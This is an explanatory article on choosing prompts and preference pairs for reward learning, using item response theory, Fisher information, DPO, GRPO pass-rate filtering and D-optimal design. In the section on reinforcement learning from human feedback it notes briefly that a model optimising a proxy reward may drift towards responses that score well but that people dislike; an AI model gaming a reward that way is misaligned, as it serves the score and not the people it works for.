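# Choosing training prompts by estimated difficulty and discrimination for reward learning

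## What is selected, and what difficulty and discrimination mean

Prompt selection for reward learning means choosing which prompts (questions or instructions to a language model) from a large pool to use for human labeling or training. The aim is to get a better model with the same amount of labeling or computation, or an equally good one with less. Some methods borrow from item response theory, a statistical approach used in educational testing. It describes an exam question by its difficulty and its discrimination, which is how sharply the question separates strong students from weak ones.

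The pools are large, and using them takes money or computation. SHP, a public set of human preferences, holds 385,000 comparisons, according to Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*. A developer who collects new comparisons has to pay people, or run another model, to judge them. Where a program can check the answers, the developer still needs computation to generate them. In *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) sample 16 answers to each of 16 prompts at every training step, 256 in all. Some of this effort is wasted, because a model learns little from a problem it always or never solves, and a judge's verdict on two nearly identical responses may be little better than chance.

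### From a prompt to a reward

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label marking which response is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. In the prompt, a user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One language model, Flan-T5-XXL, answers "Jacob Zuma", who left office in 2018. Another, GPT-4, names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source. The user prefers GPT-4's answer.

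A reward model turns many such pairs into a scoring rule. Developers often build one from a pretrained language model by swapping its final output layer for a layer that returns a single number, r, for a prompt and a response. To fit it they assume that the chance of each label depends only on the reward gap, i.e. the difference between the two scores. The usual form is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

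P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 1.5 and the Zuma answer −0.5, the gap is 2 and the predicted chance that a person prefers the Ramaphosa answer is 0.88. With equal scores it would be 0.5. Training adjusts the scores to make the labels people gave as probable as possible. Adding ten to both scores would leave the prediction unchanged, so pairwise labels determine only differences between rewards, not their absolute level, as Liu and colleagues point out.

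Developers then use the rewards in one of several ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The algorithm maximises the average reward minus a penalty, which is τ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how far two probability distributions differ) between the model in training and the model it started from. The score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for the judgement developers care about, so without the penalty the model may drift towards responses that score well but that people dislike.

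Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model. The penalised objective has a known solution, in which the reward of a response equals β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Here π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives to response y, π_ref(y) is the probability under the starting model, and β plays the part of τ. Since both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, the extra term cancels when one subtracts their rewards. What remains can go straight into the Bradley-Terry formula, and the developer trains the language model itself to minimise

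−log σ(β[log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − log(π(B)/π_ref(B))]),

where A is the preferred response. A by-product matters for data selection: any model trained in this way supplies an implicit reward, β·log(π/π_ref), and with it a reward gap for every preference pair, although nobody ever trained a reward model.

In mathematics and programming, a checker can often replace the human judge, giving correct answers a reward of 1 and incorrect answers a reward of 0. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for this setting, samples a group of answers to one prompt and computes each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative advantage. If the answers are all correct or all incorrect,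 every reward equals the mean and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. These rewards are less noisy than human labels, but Liu and colleagues note that they do not directly capture helpfulness, safety or tone.

### Three exam questions

An exam might have three questions. The first is 7 × 8, and nearly everyone gets it right. The second is a long proof that only the best students can finish. The third is so badly worded that students have to guess what the examiner meant, and strong and weak students alike get it right half the time. A teacher who looks only at the share of correct answers would think the third question was of medium difficulty and miss that it is useless for telling students apart.

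Item response theory makes the distinction explicit. It places each respondent on a scale of ability, written θ. The scale is arbitrary, with a midpoint of zero and a unit of one, and in practice most values fall between −3 and +3. The unit that respondents answer is an item, here an exam question. In the one-parameter model, or Rasch model, after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, the chance of success is

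P = σ(θ − b),

where b is the item's difficulty. The two-parameter model adds the discrimination a:

P = σ(a(θ − b)).

When θ equals b, the expression in brackets is zero and the chance of success is one half. Difficulty is thus a location on the same scale as ability. Discrimination governs how steeply the chance of success climbs around that location; the exact slope there is a/4, as McCormack, in *Item Response Theory*, an introduction from Ireland's statistics office, explains. With invented but typical values, the three questions look like this:

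| Exam question | a | b | Weak student (θ = −1) | Strong student (θ = +1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 8 | 1 | −2 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Long proof | 1 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Ambiguous question | 0 | undefined | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The ambiguous question has no defined difficulty in this sense, because when a = 0 every value of b gives the same flat line. The Rasch model cannot express this because it fixes a at 1 for every item, so it would treat an item that half the class passes as an ordinary item of medium difficulty. But the model is simpler to estimate, and under it a respondent's number of correct answers contains all the information their responses give about ability. If discriminations differ, one has to weight each correct answer by its item's a.

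Test makers do not always want high discrimination. Harris (1989), in *Comparison of 1-, 2-, and 3-Parameter IRT Models*, observes that a steeper item separates respondents over a narrower range of ability. In the extreme case, an item whose curve is a vertical step separates people above b from people below it but gives no further information about either group. (Harris also multiplies a by 1.7 in the formula, as many psychometricians do, so values of a from different sources are not always comparable.) Neither difficulty nor discrimination shows whether an item measures the right thing. Baker (2001), in *The Basics of Item Response Theory*, treats this as a separate question of validity. For example, a spelling test may have excellent discrimination and still be a poor test of arithmetic.

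A student who knows nothing still has about a one in four chance of answering a multiple-choice question with four options correctly. The three-parameter model accounts for guessing by adding a minimum chance of success, c: P = c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b)). With c = 0.25, the probability of success at θ = b is 0.625 rather than 0.5. A reward model that scored responses at random would likewise agree with about half the labels on preference pairs. A further extension also sets the maximum chance of success below 1, since even the strongest respondents sometimes fail, e.g. because the answer key is wrong.

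The Rasch and Bradley-Terry formulas have the same mathematical form but describe different events. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, derives Bradley-Terry from Rasch by treating a student as "competing" against a question, then replacing the question with a rival. In reward learning, the rivals are two responses, and Bradley-Terry gives the chance that a judge prefers response A. An item response model of the same preference pair would give the chance that a respondent, such as one of twenty reward models, picks the response that the label favours.

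*Item Response Theory for Natural Language Processing* (Lalor, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) lists several ways researchers in language processing have applied the theory: building test sets, removing training examples that are too easy or too hard, and designing curricula, which are rules that decide which examples a model sees at each stage. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), the items are the separate criteria of a grading rubric rather than questions, and the quality of a single sampled answer takes the place of the student's ability.

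One can sample a language model's answers to the same prompt a hundred times, whereas a student would remember the question. The pass rate, the share of sampled answers that a checker accepts, estimates P directly but does not determine a and b separately. For example, a model with θ = −1 passes 12% of the time on each of three prompts: one with a = 2 and b = 0, one with a = 1 and b = 1, and one with a = 0.5 and b = 3. If training raises its ability to +1, the pass rates become 88%, 50% and 27%. Prompts with the same pass rate can therefore respond very differently to the same improvement, and only data from respondents of different abilities could show this beforehand.

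### Where the choice falls

Selection can happen before labelling, when the developer has prompts, perhaps with several candidate responses to each, and must decide which comparisons to send to a judge. This is active learning, and it reduces the number of labels needed. Liu and colleagues describe it as experimental design under a limited annotation budget, where the developer can choose the annotator as well as the comparison. A common criterion is Fisher information, which measures how much an observation should make an estimate more precise. Selection can also leave the prompts unchanged. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compares strategies that share one pool of prompts and differ only in which two responses they pair for each.

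Selection can also happen among pairs that already have labels. The labels have been paid for by then, so selection saves only training computation, though leaving out harmful examples may also help. The developer also knows which response won. Qi and colleagues use a model already trained with DPO to compute an implicit reward gap for every labelled pair, rank the pairs by that gap, keep about a tenth of them, and train a different model on those.

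During reinforcement learning, the developer chooses prompts again at every step because the model keeps changing. Bae and colleagues sample a group of answers to each prompt, compute the pass rate, and add the prompt to the training batch only if the rate lies between two thresholds, for example 0.2 and 0.8. They repeat this until the batch is full. A prompt that is too hard now may qualify later in training. The method saves computation on model updates but not on sampling, because the developer must generate answers to a prompt before rejecting it.

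### Four quantities called difficulty

Papers on this topic use "difficulty" to mean at least four different things. In item response theory, difficulty is the parameter b, a property of the item that should stay fixed as respondents improve. Bae and colleagues call a prompt difficult if it has a low pass rate, which depends on both the prompt and the current model and so changes during training.

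Other papers call a preference pair difficult when its reward gap is small, but they compute the gap from different scores. Qi and colleagues use the signed gap in DPO implicit reward, so pairs on which the implicit reward contradicts the label count as the most difficult. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) uses the difference between two ratings from a language model acting as judge. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) use "difficult" in a fourth way in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*. They sample ten responses to a prompt, score them with a reward model, and call the prompt difficult if their mean score is low.

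A prompt can be easy by pass rate and still produce a pair of responses that is difficult by reward gap. For example, a current language model will name the South African president correctly almost every time, but two of its correct answers, worded almost alike, would get nearly equal scores. Advice to "train on hard examples" therefore means little unless the reader knows which quantity was measured. Qi and colleagues recommend difficult pairs, Xiao and colleagues recommend easy prompts, and Bae and colleagues recommend prompts of medium difficulty. They could all be right, because they measured different things.

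Mean reward is the measure least closely tied to difficulty in the ordinary sense. Xiao and colleagues did find that the two matched well. They had GPT-4o rate the difficulty of 800 prompts, then sorted the ratings and the mean rewards into four levels each, and the levels agreed in more than 85% of cases. But *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of public preference datasets, found that average reward tended to rise with the rated difficulty of the query, for both preferred and rejected responses. The two results are only roughly comparable, because that study scored responses already in the datasets, while Xiao and colleagues scored fresh samples from the model they meant to train. Still, on data of that kind, a developer who treated low reward as a sign of difficulty would tend to label easier queries as hard.

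## How to calculate what a prompt or comparison can teach

Fisher information measures the value of one more answer, at least when the aim is to estimate something unknown. None of the four quantities called difficulty does this. Fisher information is computed by taking the logarithm of the probability of the outcome, differentiating it with respect to the unknown, squaring the result and averaging over the possible outcomes. When it is large, the probabilities of the outcomes differ noticeably between nearby values of the unknown, so seeing the outcome helps to tell those values apart. Information from independent observations adds up, and the standard error of the estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. For example, four units of information about ability give a standard error of about 0.5.

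### One exam question

Let y be 1 if the respondent succeeds and 0 otherwise. In the two-parameter model, P = σ(a(θ − b)), and P changes with ability at the rate aP(1 − P). The log-probability of the outcome is y·log P + (1 − y)·log(1 − P). Its derivative with respect to θ simplifies to a(y − P). The average of (y − P)² is the variance of a success-or-failure outcome, P(1 − P), so

I = a²P(1 − P).

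*An Adaptive Design for Item Parameter Online Estimation and Q-Matrix Online Calibration*, a paper on computerised testing, gives the general form for any response curve as the squared slope of P divided by P(1 − P). Substituting the slope aP(1 − P) yields the same result, a²P(1 − P).

For a respondent of ability θ = 0, four exam questions compare as follows:

| a | b | P | P(1 − P) | Information |
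|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.071 |
| 0 | undefined | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

The sharp question aimed two units too high gives only slightly more information than the blunt question aimed at the right level. It would take about 14 of these sharp questions, or 16 of the blunt ones, to match a single sharp question at the right level. The last row is the ambiguous question from the earlier example. Its outcome is as unpredictable as possible, but it yields no information because the unpredictability has nothing to do with ability.

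Higher discrimination can even reduce information. For a question two units away from the respondent's ability, information is 0.049 at a = 0.5, rises to 0.110 at a = 1.2, then falls to 0.071 at a = 2 and 0.005 at a = 4. These values illustrate Harris's observation that a steep item works over a narrow range.

Benchmark designers face the same trade-off. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) fits two-parameter models to language models' results on ProofGrid, a set of formal proof tasks, and uses Fisher information to measure how well each task separates language models within a chosen band of ability. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 87.6%, 91.5% and 91% on the older MATH 500 benchmark, but 35%, 49% and 94% on one ProofGrid task. MATH 500 may still separate weaker models well, but it provides little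 information at the level of these three.

### One preference pair

Reward learning estimates the unknown rule by which a judge prefers one response to another. Suppose the reward is linear, r = w·φ, where φ is a list of numerical features of a prompt and response, and w is a list of weights. In practice, the features often come from the last internal layer of a language model; Liu and colleagues report 4,096 features for LLaMA 7B. Let Δφ be the features of response A minus those of response B. The Bradley-Terry model then gives the probability that the judge prefers A as p = σ(w·Δφ).

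The derivation runs as before. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to the weights is (y − p)Δφ, where y is 1 if the judge prefers A. There are now many unknowns, so in place of the square one multiplies this list by itself to form a matrix. Averaging over the two possible labels gives

I = p(1 − p)ΔφΔφᵀ.

The entry of ΔφΔφᵀ in row j and column k is the difference on feature j times the difference on feature k. If two responses differ by 2 on a feature for length and agree on everything else, the only non-zero entry is a 4 in the row and column for length, so the label helps estimate only the weight on length. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) derive this matrix and apply it to the final layer of neural reward models.

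With one feature, the correspondence with item response theory is exact. If the responses differ by s in that feature, then p = σ(sw), which is the two-parameter formula with a = s, θ = w and b = 0, so the feature difference is the discrimination parameter. With several features, Δφ also has a direction, which determines which combination of weights the label can help to estimate.

| | Exam question | Preference pair |
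|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Respondent's ability θ | Weights w behind the judge's choices |
| Discrimination | a | Size and direction of Δφ |
| Point of even odds | θ = b | w·Δφ = 0 |
| Outcome | Success or failure | Judge prefers A or B |
| Information | a²P(1 − P) | p(1 − p)ΔφΔφᵀ |

An examiner can set b freely by writing an easier or harder question, but b is always zero for a pair that differs in only one feature. If the pair also differs in other features, and these contribute c to the reward gap, then p = σ(sw + c), and b, the value of w that gives even odds, becomes −c/s.

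This structure also appears in personality questionnaires that ask people which of two statements describes them better. *On the Information Obtainable from Comparative Judgments* (Bürkner, 2022) expresses the information as a scalar for each pair times a matrix built from differences in how strongly the two statements reflect each trait. Pairing a statement that indicates a trait with one that indicates its opposite makes these differences large. But when a job is at stake, almost everyone picks the more flattering statement, and the answers become useless. Equally flattering statements avoid this problem, but they tend to be too similar in what they measure. Bürkner's remedies include asking how strongly people prefer one statement, because graded answers carry more information than a binary choice.

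### Why the pair nearest 50/50 can be a poor choice

A popular rule sends the judge those pairs on which the current reward model is least certain, i.e. those with p closest to one half. Shen and colleagues call this entropy sampling. It maximises p(1 − p) and ignores Δφ. With one feature and a weight of 1, the feature difference s equals the reward gap, and the information is s²σ(s)σ(−s):

| Reward gap s | Chance the judge prefers A | p(1 − p) | Information about w |
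|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.235 | 0.059 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 0.420 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.076 | 0.439 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 0.407 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.007 | 0.166 |

The information peaks where the derivative of its logarithm is zero. This gives 2/s = σ(s) − σ(−s), which holds at s ≈ 2.4. At that point the judge should prefer A about 92% of the time. The best feature difference depends on the weight, but the best reward gap is always 2.4. Because b cannot move, only a wider gap can make such a pair more discriminating, but it also makes the answer more predictable, and the two effects balance at 2.4.

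The same number appears in the statistics of experiments. *A note on locally optimal designs for generalized linear models* (Idais, 2019) considers a logistic model with two factors, no constant term and only non-negative factor values. The best design puts half of the observations on each factor alone, at a distance u that solves 2 + u + 2e^u − ue^u = 0. This rearranges to the equation above, with its root at 2.4. The restriction to non-negative values matters because differences of opposite sign could otherwise cancel, keeping p at one half however large they were.

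The worst case for the 50/50 rule is a pair of identical responses. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) found a related flaw in volume removal, a method robots used to learn what people want. It selects the question whose answer should rule out the most candidate reward functions. In their example, a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate asks its owner to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, which the owner cannot tell apart. They prove that showing the same movement twice attains the highest possible score under volume removal. They propose maximising expected information gain instead, which is the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the person's reward function were known. With identical options, the answer is an even coin flip, which has one bit of uncertainty, even when the reward function is known, so the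 gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If half of the candidate reward functions predict A and the other half predict B, all with near certainty, the overall prediction is again 50/50, but the gain is about 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

Picking the largest reward gaps, another rule Shen and colleagues describe, does not help either, because the information falls again once the gap exceeds 2.4.

### Combining many comparisons

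These one-feature figures cover a single label and a single unknown weight. With thousands of weights, the value of a pair also depends on what we have already learned from earlier labels. Let M be the sum of the information matrices of all labelled pairs. Its inverse approximates the covariance of the errors in the estimated weights. D-optimal design chooses the pairs that maximize the determinant of M, which minimizes the volume of the region of plausible weights. In *Designs for Generalized Linear Models*, Atkinson and Woods (2015) describe it as the most widely used criterion of its kind. They define efficiency so that a design with 50% efficiency needs twice as many observations as the best design to reach the same precision.

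Suppose there are two features and both weights are close to zero, so every p is about one half. Labelling a pair with Δφ = (1, 0) twice gives M diagonal entries of 0.5 and 0 and a determinant of 0, because neither label gives any information about the second weight. Labelling (1, 0) once and (0, 1) once gives diagonal entries of 0.25 and 0.25 and a determinant of 0.0625. The determinant is always zero when there are fewer labels than features, so Shen and colleagues mention a Bayesian version that adds a multiple of the identity matrix to M to represent prior beliefs about the weights.

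Adding one more pair multiplies the determinant by

1 + p(1 − p)·ΔφᵀM⁻¹Δφ.

M⁻¹ is large in directions where little is known, so near-even pairs still matter. Suppose M is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, so the first weight is well estimated and the second hardly at all. The current estimates are 1 and 0. A pair that differs by 2.4 on the first feature has the ideal reward gap but raises the determinant by only 0.4%. A pair that differs by 1 on the second feature has a predicted preference of 50% and raises the determinant by 25%. Two identical responses also have a predicted preference of 50% but don't raise the determinant at all, so the prediction alone doesn't show whether a pair tests an unlearned feature or nothing.

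A pair can also be near-even because large, well-understood differences offset each other. For example, one response may be more accurate and the other much clearer. The label then helps establish how the judge weighs accuracy against clarity.

Before any labels are collected, all estimated weights may be zero. Every p is then one half, and only the feature differences matter. *Optimal 2^K Paired Comparison Designs for Third-Order Interactions* (2019) notes that the Bradley-Terry information matrix then matches that of a linear model. Shen and colleagues include a rule that uses only these differences, maximising the determinant of the summed ΔφΔφᵀ.

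Computerised tests use the same criterion when they measure several traits at once. *Initial Development of a Multidimensional Computerized Adaptive Test for Intensive Longitudinal Assessment* describes a suicide-risk questionnaire covering 14 domains. It starts with the most informative question from each domain, then selects each further question by the determinant. The section on choosing comparisons covers the evidence on whether D-optimal selection saves labels for reward models.

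The best pairs depend on p, which depends on the weights that the labels are meant to reveal. Shen and colleagues use the current model's estimate, which can mislead badly. Suppose the estimated weight on a feature is 0 and its true value is 2. A pair that differs by 3 on this feature appears to provide 9 × 0.25 = 2.25 units of information. But the judge will prefer one side 99.8% of the time, so the pair actually provides 0.022. A pair that differs by 1 appears to provide only 0.25 but actually provides 0.105. Atkinson and Woods describe several remedies, including averaging over a range of plausible weights and choosing observations in stages. *On the robustness of locally D-optimal designs under parameter uncertainty* (2026) finds, for one set of logistic examples, that a design based on a single guess loses little efficiency when uncertainty is small, and more as uncertainty about the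 slope grows.

The pair with a difference of 3 would be useful, however, if the developer did not know whether the weight was +2 or −2. The label would almost certainly show which was correct, a gain of nearly one bit. Fisher information does not capture this because it concerns small changes around a single value, while expected information gain accounts for all the values the weight might have. The two agree once the remaining uncertainty is small. The information gain, in natural-logarithm units, is then about half of p(1 − p)·ΔφᵀM⁻¹Δφ.

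D-optimality treats all weights alike. A developer who cares about the predicted scores of particular responses might instead minimise the variance of those predictions, which statisticians call G-optimality.

### From pairs to prompts

A prompt has no Δφ of its own. Its value depends on the responses that a model is likely to write, so one averages the information matrix over pairs of responses drawn from that model:

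J(prompt) = average of p(1 − p)ΔφΔφᵀ.

The order of operations matters. Averaging the predicted preferences first would give exactly 50% for every prompt, because which response is called A is arbitrary.

In a simple case, a model's responses to a prompt are either good or bad, a share q of them are good, and the reward gap between the two kinds is 2.4. Comparing two random responses gives information only if one is good and the other is bad, which happens with probability 2q(1 − q). Each such comparison gives 0.439 units, so the prompt yields on average 0.22 units per label when q is 0.5 and 0.08 when q is 0.1. A question such as 7 × 8 yields almost nothing because a current model always answers it in much the same way.

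Instead of comparing random responses, a developer can generate many and send the judge a pair that contrasts. With 16 responses to the prompt with q = 0.1, there is an 81% chance that both kinds occur. This raises the expected value of the label from 0.08 to 0.36, close to the maximum of 0.44. The choice of prompt therefore matters less when the developer can easily generate many responses and has a fair idea of which ones differ. This also means that a prompt's value depends on the model that generates the responses.

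### Pass-or-fail rewards

The product p(1 − p) appears a third time when a checker marks answers right or wrong and the developer trains the language model directly on these rewards. Here p is the pass rate. Let R be 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and let ∇ stand for the derivative with respect to all the parameters of the model. Since p is the total probability of correct answers, its gradient is the average of R·∇log π(y) over sampled answers y. Subtracting p from R changes nothing, because ∇log π(y) averages to zero, so ∇p is also the average of (R − p)·∇log π(y). A share p of the answers are correct and have R − p = 1 − p. The remaining 1 − p are wrong and have R − p = −p. Collecting terms gives

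∇p = p(1 − p)(g₊ − g₋),

where g₊ and g₋ are the average of ∇log π(y) over correct and over wrong answers. The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of the reward. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, obtain this form for a standard training algorithm and show that GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, uses the square root of p(1 − p) instead. Compared with a prompt at 50%, a prompt with a pass rate of 10% thus has a factor of 36% under the first algorithm and 60% under GRPO. At a pass rate of 1% the figures are 4% and 20%.

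The gradient can be largest at a pass rate other than 50%, because g₊ − g₋ also depends on the pass rate. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) shows that the average over failed answers equals −∇p/(1 − p). By the same argument, the average over correct answers is ∇p/p. So g₊ − g₋ equals ∇p divided by p(1 − p), which cancels the factor in front. The formula therefore splits the gradient into two parts but doesn't determine its size. *LearnAlign* (2025) proves that the size is proportional to p(1 − p) in the special case of one correct answer, one wrong answer and a fixed state of the model. For real prompts with many possible answers, proportionality is an approximation.

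The case for a 50% pass rate is stronger when judged by how often a group of sampled answers contains both correct and wrong ones. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2026) lists this chance among four measures that all peak at 50%. With eight answers per prompt, the chance is 99% at a pass rate of 50%, 57% at 10% and 8% at 1%. Another of the measures is the number of pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, which is 16 when four of the eight answers are correct and 7 when only one is.

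Bae and colleagues reach p(1 − p) differently. They give p(1 − p)/(2β²) as a lower bound on the distance between the starting model and the best model under a Kullback-Leibler penalty of strength β. This expression is a good approximation when β is large, but it is not a true lower bound. At p = 0.5 and β = 1, it gives 0.125, while their exact formula, log(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)) − p/β, gives 0.120. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.1, the exact distance is greatest at a pass rate of about 10%, so the model has furthest to go on hard prompts, even if its first steps on them are small. This weakens the theoretical argument that 50% is special, but not their experiments on filtering by pass rate, which a later section covers.

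### Measuring and teaching

An exam is supposed to measure a student's ability without changing it. Reward model training is similar, because the judge's preferences stay roughly the same during labeling. The developer wants a more precise estimate of those preferences, so information is a sensible measure of how valuable a prompt or comparison is.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the respondent is the model in training, and the purpose is to change it. In the previous section, a model with θ = −1 passes each of three prompts 12% of the time. The prompts' information about ability is 0.42, 0.105 and 0.026, in proportion to a². These figures don't measure how much training on each prompt would raise ability, and neither do the pass rates predicted for a given rise in ability. A question that depends on one obscure fact may separate strong models from weak ones very well, yet a model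 that learns the answer may have gained only that fact. A prompt that discriminates poorly may still give practice in a method that is useful in hundreds of other problems.

The gradient formula makes the difference more precise. Write D for g₊ − g₋. A small training step of size η on prompt i changes the pass rate on prompt j by approximately

η·pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)·pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)·(Dᵢ·Dⱼ).

The last factor measures whether the two prompts push the model's parameters in similar directions. If it is zero, training on prompt i has no effect on performance on prompt j, even at a pass rate of 50%, and if it is negative, training on i makes performance on j worse. *LearnAlign* therefore combines p(1 − p) with a measure of how closely the gradients of different prompts align. Zhu and colleagues, who target a 50% pass rate, likewise call it a "reward-side signal target, not a global curriculum optimum".

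Training also makes old calculations out of date, because it changes θ. A prompt with a = 2 and b = 0 gives 1.00 unit of information when θ is 0, 0.42 when θ is 1 and 0.07 when θ is 2. For this reason, Zhu and colleagues adjust their method continually during training.

### Assumptions that fail

A single number θ cannot describe a language model that is strong at programming and weak at poetry. With several abilities, discrimination becomes a list a, with one number per ability, and the information becomes P(1 − P)aaᵀ, the same form as for preference pairs. This works only if one knows which abilities to include.

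The most informative comparison also depends on the annotator. Liu and colleagues describe models in which each annotator has a consistency parameter, here written κ, so that the chance of preferring A is σ(κ × reward gap). The formula for information gains a factor of κ². For an annotator with κ = 0.5, the most informative reward gap in the one-feature example is 4.8 instead of 2.4, and a label at that gap is as informative as a fully consistent annotator's label at 2.4. If the gap stays at 2.4, the information is 0.26 instead of 0.44. Less consistent annotators should therefore get more obvious comparisons, provided that κ is known and such pairs exist.

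The formulas also depend on the response curve being correct. If one label in twenty is flipped at random, the best reward gap in the one-feature example drops from 2.4 to about 2.0, and the most information a label can provide falls from 0.44 to 0.27. In a neural reward model, the features themselves change during training, and Liu and colleagues note that the quality of the usual local approximations "has not been fully studied". Optimal designs can hide such errors, because a design with the minimum number of distinct observation points provides no way to check the model, as Atkinson and Woods point out. A developer who labelled only pairs with a predicted gap of 2.4 could not tell whether the curve was wrong elsewhere, which is a reason to label some random pairs as well.

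Information from separate outcomes adds up only if the outcomes are independent once ability is taken into account. Exam questions about the same reading passage violate this, because a student who misreads the passage may fail them all. *Testlet-Based Multidimensional Adaptive Testing* describes a model with an extra term for each such group of questions. Prompts written from one template, or many comparisons by one annotator, can create the same problem. If ten outcomes still have a correlation of 0.3 with one another after accounting for ability, their average is about as precise as the average of 2.7 independent outcomes. Treating them as independent would make the estimate look nearly twice as precise as it is.

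## Estimating difficulty and discrimination from a table of responses

The information formulas require values for a and b, which a developer has to estimate from many records of whether a given respondent succeeded on a given item. Exam boards do this with thousands of students per question. Researchers who apply the method to AI usually have only tens or hundreds of language models, many of them nearly identical, which limits how far they can trust the estimates.

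### Why one model's pass rate is not enough

In the two-parameter model, the logarithm of the odds of success is

log(P/(1 − P)) = a(θ − b).

One model's pass rate on a prompt therefore determines the product but not its separate factors. If every prompt had the same discrimination, as the Rasch model assumes, one model's pass rates would be enough to place prompts relative to one another. Prompts that the model passes 88% and 12% of the time have log-odds of 2 and −2, so with a = 1 their difficulties are 4 units apart. When discriminations differ, the pass rates may not even rank prompts correctly by difficulty. The three prompts in the first section, for example, had the same pass rate but different difficulties. In that case, a pass rate below one half shows only that b is above the model's ability.

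Sampling more answers gives a more precise estimate of the product but does not separate its factors. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) point out in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that repeated queries to one fixed model may reduce noise but do not create new respondents.

A second model of different ability does split the product. If the two models have abilities θ₁ and θ₂ and log-odds L₁ and L₂ on the same prompt, then

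a = (L₂ − L₁)/(θ₂ − θ₁) and b = θ₁ − L₁/a.

Suppose two respondents have abilities of −1 and +1. A prompt with pass rates of 12% and 88% has log-odds of −2 and 2, which gives a = 2 and b = 0. A prompt with pass rates of 12% and 27% has log-odds of −2 and −1, which gives a = 0.5 and b = 3. With only two respondents, the equations fit almost any pair of pass rates exactly, so testing the model requires at least a third. In practice, one must also estimate the abilities from the same data.

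### From responses to estimates

The first step is to choose respondents that differ in ability. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, added four weak language models to eight strong ones, because strong models alone would solve most questions and hide the differences in discrimination. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, ran no models at this stage and instead used existing results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. This is possible only where someone has published results for each question. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a science of AI evaluation needs such question-level data.

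The results go into a response matrix. In this invented extract, six language models, ordered by their results on many other questions, answer four questions:

| Exam question | A (weakest) | B | C | D | E | F (strongest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Every model passes question 1, so the fit keeps improving as b falls towards minus infinity, and the question provides no information about differences among these six. Researchers drop such questions, along with those that every respondent fails. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) started with 5,255 prompts from eight safety benchmarks in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* and kept 5,067 after removing unanswered and unanimous ones.

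Half of the models pass each of the other three questions, but a different half each time. Question 3 has an ordinary positive discrimination. Weaker models do better on question 4, which may mean that its answer key is wrong. The next section covers this problem. Question 2 separates the stronger models from the weaker ones perfectly, so the fit keeps improving as its discrimination, a, rises towards infinity. With only six models, a perfect split can easily happen by chance.

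Before fitting, one has to fix the scale, because adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves all predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all while halving every a. A common convention scales abilities so that the respondents have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The estimates then depend on who the respondents are. For example, a question with b = 1 among weak models might have b = −1 among strong ones.

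The simplest method starts from a guess at each respondent's ability, such as their share of successes, and then alternates between two steps. The first step treats the abilities as known and fits an ordinary logistic regression of success on ability for each item. The slope is a, and b is minus the intercept divided by the slope. The second step treats the item parameters as known and finds the θ that makes each respondent's results most probable. The steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. Takayama and Shimizu fit their model this way and warn that the procedure may settle on a solution that is not the best one. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, raise the more fundamental objection that adding respondents does not make the errors in the item parameters vanish, because each new respondent brings another unknown ability.

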